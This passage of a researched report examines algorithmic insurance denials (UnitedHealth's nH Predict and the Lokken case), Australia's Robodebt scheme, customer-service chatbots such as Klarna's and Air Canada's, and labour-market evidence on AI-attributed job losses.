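People who appeal are not a random sample. Those with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate, but some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the facility may have sent in missing records. Nor does the reversal rate measure the accuracy of nH Predict, which forecasts days of care. Measuring its accuracy would require comparing its forecasts with the care patients turned out to need,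 including patients who never received a denial.

The 0.2% figure is even less reliable. The plaintiffs took it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people under 65. Better figures for Medicare Advantage now exist. The first row below comes from Potter, and the others come from the federal health department's inspector general, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

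| Requests for approval in advance | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2023 | 6% | 12% | Over 80% | About 10% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Patients appeal far more often than the complaint suggests, and those who appeal a refusal of nursing facility care nearly always win. KFF, a health policy research group, says this success rate raises the question of whether insurers routinely refuse such care wrongly. It also suggests that insurers may reverse their own denials to protect a plan's public quality rating, since any denial they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the rating.

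The inspector general's figures span many insurers and include only requests made in advance, whereas several of the plaintiffs lost coverage during a stay. UnitedHealth says its coordinators have not used nH Predict for advance requests since May 2023. The figures are therefore good evidence about how appeals work, but not about nH Predict.

### Why errors persist when few people appeal

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 nursing facility stays at $16,000 each, about what traditional Medicare paid for a stay in 2023. If 18% of patients appeal and 95% of those win, the insurer pays for 171 stays, or $2.7 million. It keeps the other $13.3 million, less whatever it spends on care at home instead. In Shavell's model, *p* is 0.17. If patients appealed and won at the rates given in the complaint, the insurer would pay for about two stays.

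No one at the insurer has to intend this. Managers see lower costs, and 820 of the 1,000 errors never lead to an appeal that might prompt a check of the system. If the database records the shortened stays as ordinary ones, later forecasts will be shorter too. Whether nH Predict's database works this way is not public.

A successful appeal also restores cover for just one patient, and sometimes not for long. Glennette Kell of Oregon had been in a nursing facility for two weeks after emergency leg surgery when UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. An outside reviewer reversed the decision on 27 September 2023. By then UnitedHealth had sent a second denial, and on 5 October it told her again that it was ending her cover. Kell lost her next appeal and, according to the complaint, paid about $10,000 to stay. After another operation that November, she went home rather than go through the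 same process again.

### Denials after 2019

Senate investigators looked at how often the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay. U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) gives these rates for UnitedHealth's advance decisions:

| Year | Post-acute requests denied |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% |
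| 2022 | 22.7% |

UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealth and CVS denied requests for post-acute care about three times as often as requests overall, and Humana more than 16 times as often. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that the investigators accused the companies of "intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits".

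NaviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' account. But many insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, which probably lowered the 2020 rate. The overall rates also include rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict, though the rate for nursing facilities rose too. A higher denial rate does not show which denials were wrong or whether software caused them.

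### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his stay in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying he no longer needed to be there. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota and want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict.

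Medicare law normally requires patients to complete four levels of appeal before they can go to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issues new denials after patients win appeals, and pays the few claims that come near the end of the process, which would leave hardly anyone able to finish it. Tunheim had to assume at this stage of the case that the allegations were true.

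Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare standards already govern how insurers decide on coverage, and they override state law on the same subject. The five were unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, and claims under the laws of Oregon, Minnesota and California. Each would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's decisions, or how it made them, were reasonable.

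The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding how much care anyone needed. The case is now about who made the decisions, so a patient has no claim in it if a careless doctor refused care without using software.

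The parties then fought over documents. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins divided them as follows:

| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
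| Savings on post-acute care that the company expected from buying naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Performance reviews, pay and discipline of staff who recommend post-acute care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Government investigations of its use of AI in post-acute care, and its AI review board's work on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

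The plaintiffs can therefore find out what managers told employees to do with the forecasts, but they will have trouble testing how accurate the forecasts were. Evidence of those instructions may be enough for a contract claim, but it would not prove that the program was inaccurate.

The plaintiffs also need a way to calculate damages for thousands of people with different illnesses. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes measuring how much members overpaid for plans without the promised human review. This helps a class action because it avoids arguing over each patient's condition, but it could produce small awards. Kell paid a premium of $130 a month. If the missing review made her plan worth 10% less, she overpaid by $156 a year, a tiny fraction of what she spent on care. Many Medicare Advantage members pay no separate premium. The plaintiffs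 have proposed ordinary compensation as an alternative.

UnitedHealth now also disputes the premium theory under the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In the latest known ruling in the case, Elkins let the company add this defence on 1 September 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies the 90% figure and argues that the case is unsuitable for a class action. The court has not certified a class.

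Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let at least part of the suit proceed.

### Rules on AI in coverage decisions

An April 2023 rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers since 2024 to base decisions on the individual patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. ACDIS's *UHC sued for unethical use of AI in skilled nursing facility denials* reports that the rule also requires a "physician or other appropriate health care professional" with relevant expertise to review a denial on medical grounds. Under February 2024 guidance on applying the rule to software, an insurer may use an algorithm to help with a decision, but may not end a nursing facility stay solely because an algorithm predicted that it would be over by then.

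This guidance forbids almost exactly what the Lokken plaintiffs describe. But it gives patients no right to sue for damages, and the plaintiffs lost most of their state claims because federal standards exist. Enforcement depends mainly on Medicare's audits. Regulators proposed further rules on AI in late 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

Several states have gone further. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any denial on medical grounds. Texas and Arizona have since passed laws with similar aims. These laws apply to many private plans, but federal law is likely to override them for Medicare Advantage, as it overrode the claims in Minnesota.

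Requiring human review also helps only if the reviewers properly examine the claims. Patients suing another insurer, Cigna, allege that its doctors used a program to reject claims in batches, at about one a second. Every denial had a doctor's name on it, so to detect this, a regulator would need to know how long reviews take and how often doctors disagree with the software. Medicare expects to require more detailed figures on denials and appeals from 2027, but KFF notes that the figures will take several years to appear.

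Traditional Medicare rarely requires approval in advance, but in January 2026 it began a trial of AI-assisted review called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations, but only a clinician can deny a request.

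The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, so they have much the same reason as an insurer to refuse care. To guard against this, Medicare adjusts their pay for the quality of their reviews. But if Medicare learns of wrong denials mainly through appeals, and few patients or doctors appeal, the adjustment will miss most wrong denials. Checking a random sample of denials, appealed or not, would measure the error rate directly.

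### Robodebt

Robodebt's central rule was simple division, with no machine learning. Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office mostly had annual income figures. From 2015 the government matched these figures against benefit records. Where they differed and the person did not supply other evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

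In a hypothetical case, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight from January to June. A simplified rule reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| | What happened, January to June | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 50% × A$900 = A$450 |
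| Correct benefit | A$550 | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

This person was honest and received the right amount, but now has a bill for A$5,850. The government often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435. Averaging is reliable only when income is steady, and people who need benefits for part of a year usually have unsteady incomes.

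Officials had used averaging before, but generally with more investigation, much of which Robodebt removed. By late 2016 the government was sending about 20,000 letters a week, as many as it had previously sent in a year. Recipients had to find payslips from years earlier to prove they did not owe the money. If they could not, or if the letter went to an old address, the government kept the averaged figure. Debt collectors pursued some recipients, and the government took others' tax refunds.

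Victims began comparing their letters in late 2016, through journalists and a volunteer website called Not My Debt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled several times that an average was not enough to prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and they were not binding in other cases. The government did not change the scheme or file an appeal, which could have led to a public ruling.

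Victoria Legal Aid then brought test cases in the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, leaving the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato's case succeeded. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt and stopped relying on averaging alone.

### Refunds, compensation and a royal commission

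The fullest count comes from Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the rest, and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law, and that the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. She also found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected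 the finding. Families told the inquiry about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The scheme even lost money. Holmes put its net cost to the government at about A$565 million, after savings of only A$406 million.

The inquiry's evidence helped victims reopen their case, because it suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus costs. If the 433,000 people shared the A$475 million equally, each would get about A$1,100.

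### Why the Australians got their money back

Robodebt's victims shared one legal question, which was whether averaged income could prove a debt. Once the government accepted that it could not, it did not matter how each person had earned their money. The government also had a record of every debt and repayment, so it could refund most people without asking them to claim. A person with old payslips could show the error by redoing the calculation. By contrast, patients who asked for their nH Predict reports were told that the information was proprietary, according to the complaint.

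Even so, the first refunds came about four years after the scheme's mass letters began. The government avoided a binding ruling by not appealing its losses and dropping Masterton's debt. The Lokken plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of a similar tactic, paying the few claims that get far enough to produce a final decision. In both cases, conceding to one persistent person costs little and lets the system keep running for everyone else.

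The American plaintiffs face further delays that the Australians did not. Federal law has barred most of their claims. The royal commission published the Australian government's internal documents, but no inquiry has published UnitedHealth's. A finding that UnitedHealth broke its promise would not show how many more days of care each patient needed. Some plaintiffs, including Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, have died since the case began, and their estates have taken their places.

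## Customer service: chatbots in place of staff

A company that replaces customer service staff with a chatbot can harm both employees, who may lose their jobs, and customers, who may get wrong answers or give up on money the company owes them. As with denied insurance claims, the errors can go on for years if few people challenge them.

### The company's sum

*Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person answers it and pennies when an AI system does. Suppose a company gets a million calls a year and pays $5 for staff to answer each one. It then has a bot answer every call first, at 20 cents each. The bot resolves 650,000 calls and passes 300,000 harder ones to staff, which cost $7 each because they take longer. The other 50,000 callers, whom the staff would have helped, get a wrong answer or give up.

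The company now spends $200,000 on the bot and $2.1 million on staff instead of $5 million. Its accounts leave out what customers gain and lose:

| | Calculation | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| The company's saving | $5 million − $2.3 million | +$2.7 million |
| Shorter waits for callers the bot helps | 650,000 × 5 minutes, at $20 an hour | +$1.1 million |
| Time spent on the bot before reaching a person | 300,000 × 6 minutes, at $20 an hour | −$0.6 million |
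| Wrong answers and abandoned complaints | 50,000 × $40 | −$2.0 million |
| Total | | +$1.2 million |

On these figures, the bot leaves customers and the company better off overall. But if each unsolved problem costs the customer $100 instead of $40, together they are $1.8 million worse off, even though the company still saves $2.7 million. The company may pay for some of the customers' losses later, when they call again or leave, but a manager who looks only at the cost per call won't see that. The table also leaves out what dismissed staff lose while they look for other work.

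### Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its new assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats and, by Klarna's own estimate, did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and needed less than 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

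The 700 figure measures workload, not the number of people Klarna dismissed. Klarna bought much of its customer service from contractors, and it was still using "the few thousand human agents" in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Many of the jobs at risk were therefore at other companies, which makes any losses hard to trace to Klarna. Klarna also cut its own workforce, partly by not replacing people who left.

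In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted in Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) that the company had gone too far in cutting customer service costs and had ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna changed its policy on access to a person, but its return to hiring was small. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that the hiring began with two freelance agents, in a pilot that lets people work from home and choose their hours. Apart from these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. Klarna told investors that its headcount at the end of 2025 was 49% lower than three years earlier.

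Klarna's accounts partly support its claims about savings. Its customer service cost per transaction fell from 32 cents in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025, according to CX Dive (2025). But Fintech Takes notes that customer service and operations costs were already falling before the assistant launched. They fell by $47 million in 2023, to $240 million, and by another $37 million in 2024. Klarna credited the assistant with saving $39 million in 2024 in its stock market filing, The Information reported. If that figure is right, costs would have risen slightly in 2024 without the assistant, after falling steeply the year before. This is possible in a growing business, but the accounts alone cannot confirm it.

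In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million. But CX Dive noted that customer service and operations had cost $50 million in the latest quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Active users had grown faster, by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

Klarna's claim that customers are equally satisfied with the assistant is harder to assess, because the assistant and the staff get different questions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told CX Dive that the assistant handled simple, repetitive questions well, but that customers complained of generic answers to complicated ones. Suppose 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones are satisfied, whoever answers. An assistant that gets only simple questions would then score 90%, and staff who get only hard ones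 would score 70%. So if the assistant only matches the staff's score, it is probably worse than they would be at answering the same questions.

### Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, reversed job cuts within weeks of announcing them. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with a "voice bot" on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

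Staff disputed this. The Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Both accounts could be true if the bot took 2,000 calls a week while the total number of calls grew by more than that.

Even if the bank's figure was right, it hardly justified 45 job cuts. Two thousand calls a week is about nine per working day for each of the 45 employees. If an agent normally takes 40 calls a day, the bot had replaced the work of ten people.

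The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted its error, as it confirmed to Information Age (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The affected employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave. Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, told The Nightly that the 45 workers had already been through weeks of stress (*Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). She accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs.

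The staff could compare the bank's claim with the calls coming in, and they had a union to dispute it. Customers usually have no organization to dispute such claims for them, and a customer on hold knows only how long their own call has taken.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,630 and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to another page of the site, which gave the correct rule.

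An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon. Moffatt took the case without a lawyer to British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

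Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. Such claims are an important exception to the general rule that people cannot recover pure economic loss for negligence. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision does not bind other courts or make companies strictly liable for everything their chatbots write. Air Canada lost partly because it gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, and so no evidence that it had taken care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that a rare mistake was not negligent.

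The number of other passengers who relied on the same advice is unknown. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may well have followed a fixed script, in which case everyone who asked the same question would have got the same wrong answer. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for 15 months. Most people would not pursue a claim that long for C$650, and many would not have the evidence.

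### AI that assists the staff

A company can also use AI to advise the staff who answer customers. The best-known evidence that this improves service comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025). They studied more than 5,000 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support by text chat to customers of an American software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

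Because agents got the assistant at different times, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by about 30%. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

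The likely reason is that the assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, and so passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Some of the improvement lasted during outages, which suggests that agents had learned from the assistant. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

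Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School later found similar results in a randomised experiment at a meal delivery company. Agents who received AI suggestions replied about a fifth faster, and their customers' messages became more positive. Less experienced agents again gained the most.

A person checked each suggestion before the customer saw it, so these results do not show that a bot could do the work alone. They also do not show that jobs are safe. If each agent solves 15% more problems an hour, the same number of problems takes 13% fewer hours (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87), so employers need fewer staff unless better or cheaper service brings in enough extra work.

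### Call centre jobs

Call centre employment is falling worldwide. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Revelio's best evidence that the cause is specific to call centres comes from middle-income countries. Before ChatGPT, call centre jobs there grew in line with other office and administrative jobs. Since then, they have stalled or declined while other white-collar work has kept growing. A general slump would not produce that pattern, but simpler forms of self-service might.

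Revelio also followed workers in those middle-income countries who moved to other work. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get the most from a product), or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Call centres have been a common way for women and young people in poorer countries to enter office work, so some of those harmed are people who will never get that first job.

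The United States shows a smaller fall. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official figures of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and, in its April 2026 issue, 2,753,000, a drop of 3.7%. The article, written by consultants, suggests that the true drop may be closer to 10%. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that customer service job advertisements are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs are above theirs.

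Such a decline can happen with few layoffs. According to Contact Center Pipeline, 30% to 45% of American call centre staff leave each year. At a rate of 30%, a call centre that stops hiring loses half its staff in about two years without dismissing anyone. The people who would have filled those jobs do not know it, and no court could identify them.

In the Philippines, by contrast, the outsourcing industry association counted 1.68 million workers in contact centres and business process management in 2025, about 60,000 (3.7%) more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). However, the industry has cut its 2028 target for total outsourcing employment from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million.

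The two sets of figures do not necessarily conflict. The Philippine figures cover 2025 and include office work other than customer service, while Revelio's run into 2026, when the decline steepened. Employment can also rise in one country while it falls worldwide if companies move work there from more expensive places. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that American companies are still doing this. The economist JC Punongbayan, who wrote the Straits Times article, adds that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without automation.

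### A right to reach a person

Some legislators have responded by giving customers a right to talk to a person. In the earlier example, letting all 50,000 callers whom the bot failed reach staff, at $7 each, would cost the company $350,000 of its $2.7 million saving and prevent $2 million of losses.

Spain has gone furthest with its customer service law of December 2025, which covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. They may not rely on bots alone and must connect customers to a person on request. The law also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes, because long waits would undermine the right to reach a person. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply.

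The European Union has a narrower rule, in a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states have had to apply since 19 June 2026. It lets consumers dealing with a chatbot or similar online tool ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The European Commission consulted in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which could extend the idea to other industries, and scheduled its proposal for late 2026. Since August 2026 the AI Act has also required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

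Customers in the United States have no general right to reach a human agent. Since 2024, federal law has required larger US airlines to offer free access to a live agent at all hours, by phone, chat or text. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks, announced in August 2024 that it would write a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not proposed one when the administration changed five months later.

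The main federal bill is the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced in July 2025. It would require companies to tell callers when they are using AI, say where a human agent is, and transfer callers to a person in the United States on request. A company that moved call centre work abroad would have to notify the government 120 days ahead and could lose federal grants and loans. In November 2026 The Straits Times treated the bill as pending, along with Federal Communications Commission proposals to bring call centres back to the country, and warned that even the prospect of such rules could discourage hiring in the Philippines.

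A right to speak to a person helps customers who know that the chatbot has failed them, but it would probably not have helped Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. Moffatt did phone an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against late applications.

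## Layoffs blamed on AI: what the job data show

Employers say AI is replacing staff in call centres and other workplaces. In the first eleven months of 2026, American employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 announced job cuts, 21% of all the cuts they announced. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help dismissed employees find new work. Economists use payroll records, surveys and government data to measure AI's actual effect on employment. So far they have found little effect on the workforce as a whole, but possibly a large one on people starting their careers.

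### The Challenger count

Challenger collects job cuts from company statements, news reports and official layoff notices, and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It has had a category for AI since 2023. Challenger does not verify the reasons, and employers don't always make the cuts they announce, as Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) points out.

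One large announcement can sharply raise the monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI. Employers attributed 8,688 cuts to AI from August to October 2026, then 20,992 in November alone. That month the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that by 2030 it would cut 20–30% of the jobs in its product supply division, partly because of AI. Cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 in November from 1,380 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably explains most of November's jump in cuts attributed to AI, although the company will take about four years to carry it out.

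The 21% share is also high partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Total announced cuts fell 41%, from 1,170,821 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 692,510. More than half of the drop was in government, which had made very large cuts in 2025. Over the same period, AI-attributed cuts rose from 54,694 to 142,393. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%, up from just under 5%.

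Most layoffs never reach Challenger at all, because a restaurant or a building firm that lets three people go does not issue a press release. The official Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey asks a sample of employers of all sizes how many people they dismissed. It recorded 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), and 1.567 million in October, according to Carter (2026), in *Job Market*. At 1.6 million a month, the comparison for January to November looks like this:

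| | Number | Share of all layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All US layoffs and discharges | about 17.6 million | 100% |
| Cuts in Challenger's count | 692,510 | 3.9% |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 142,393 | 0.8% |

### Why the stated reason can mislead

A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors prefer a company that is modernising to one that hired too many people. Critics call this "AI washing". In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But Block had more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2023, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the cut simply reversed that growth. A company may also dismiss people to free up money for AI chips and data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs even though it has not taken over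 the work.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. The article suggests testing an employer's explanation by checking whether its plan names the work that AI will change. If it does not, the plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

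An employer's stated reason for layoffs can also hide an effect of AI. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs from October 2025 to early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. An employer that cuts its graduate hiring from 100 a year to 60 has no layoffs to announce. Challenger's count could therefore be much too high or much too low.

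### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a large language model could take over or speed up.

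Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so AI has not emptied those occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, exposed and less exposed jobs moved in opposite directions:

- Two most exposed groups: down about 11%, to 89% of the starting level
- Three least exposed groups: up about 10%, to 110%
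- Gap: 1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, so Challenger's count would largely miss it. The declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has barely adjusted. One explanation for the gap is that AI is better at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is much of what new graduates offer, than at what people learn on the job.

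The 19% is a gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share of exposed jobs that have disappeared. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten of the first group become electricians. The numbers are now 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has work. Such moves are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew.

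Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They point to three weaknesses:

- Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.
- The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar education.
- It is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample has too many large firms and too many exposed jobs to represent the whole economy.

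The main rival explanation is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and hurt hiring in technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) and their August update that the gap persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Higher rates also don't explain why the declines are in jobs where AI does the task itself. They also argue that the fall after November 2022 was more than a return to normal after the pandemic, because exposed occupations were already back to roughly their earlier relative position by then.

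Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. In firms that had begun to adopt generative AI, junior employment fell relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment did not. But firms that adopt AI differ from other firms, and may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

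Even if AI caused the whole gap, hardly anyone could prove that it was the reason they weren't hired. If an employer that used to hire 100 of its 500 applicants now hires 81, it rejects 419 people, 19 of whom it would otherwise have hired. Each rejected applicant has less than a 5% chance of being one of those 19, which is far too low to win in court.

### Studies that find little change

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, tracks the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce. If clerks fall from 20% to 18% of workers while nurses and drivers each gain one percentage point, the mix has changed by two points. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the mix should be changing unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises the lab's results, which showed broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

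The Budget Lab at Yale found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The mix of jobs changed slightly faster in the early months of AI's spread than it did when computers and the internet spread, but not by enough to suggest a break with the past. People who had lost jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer.

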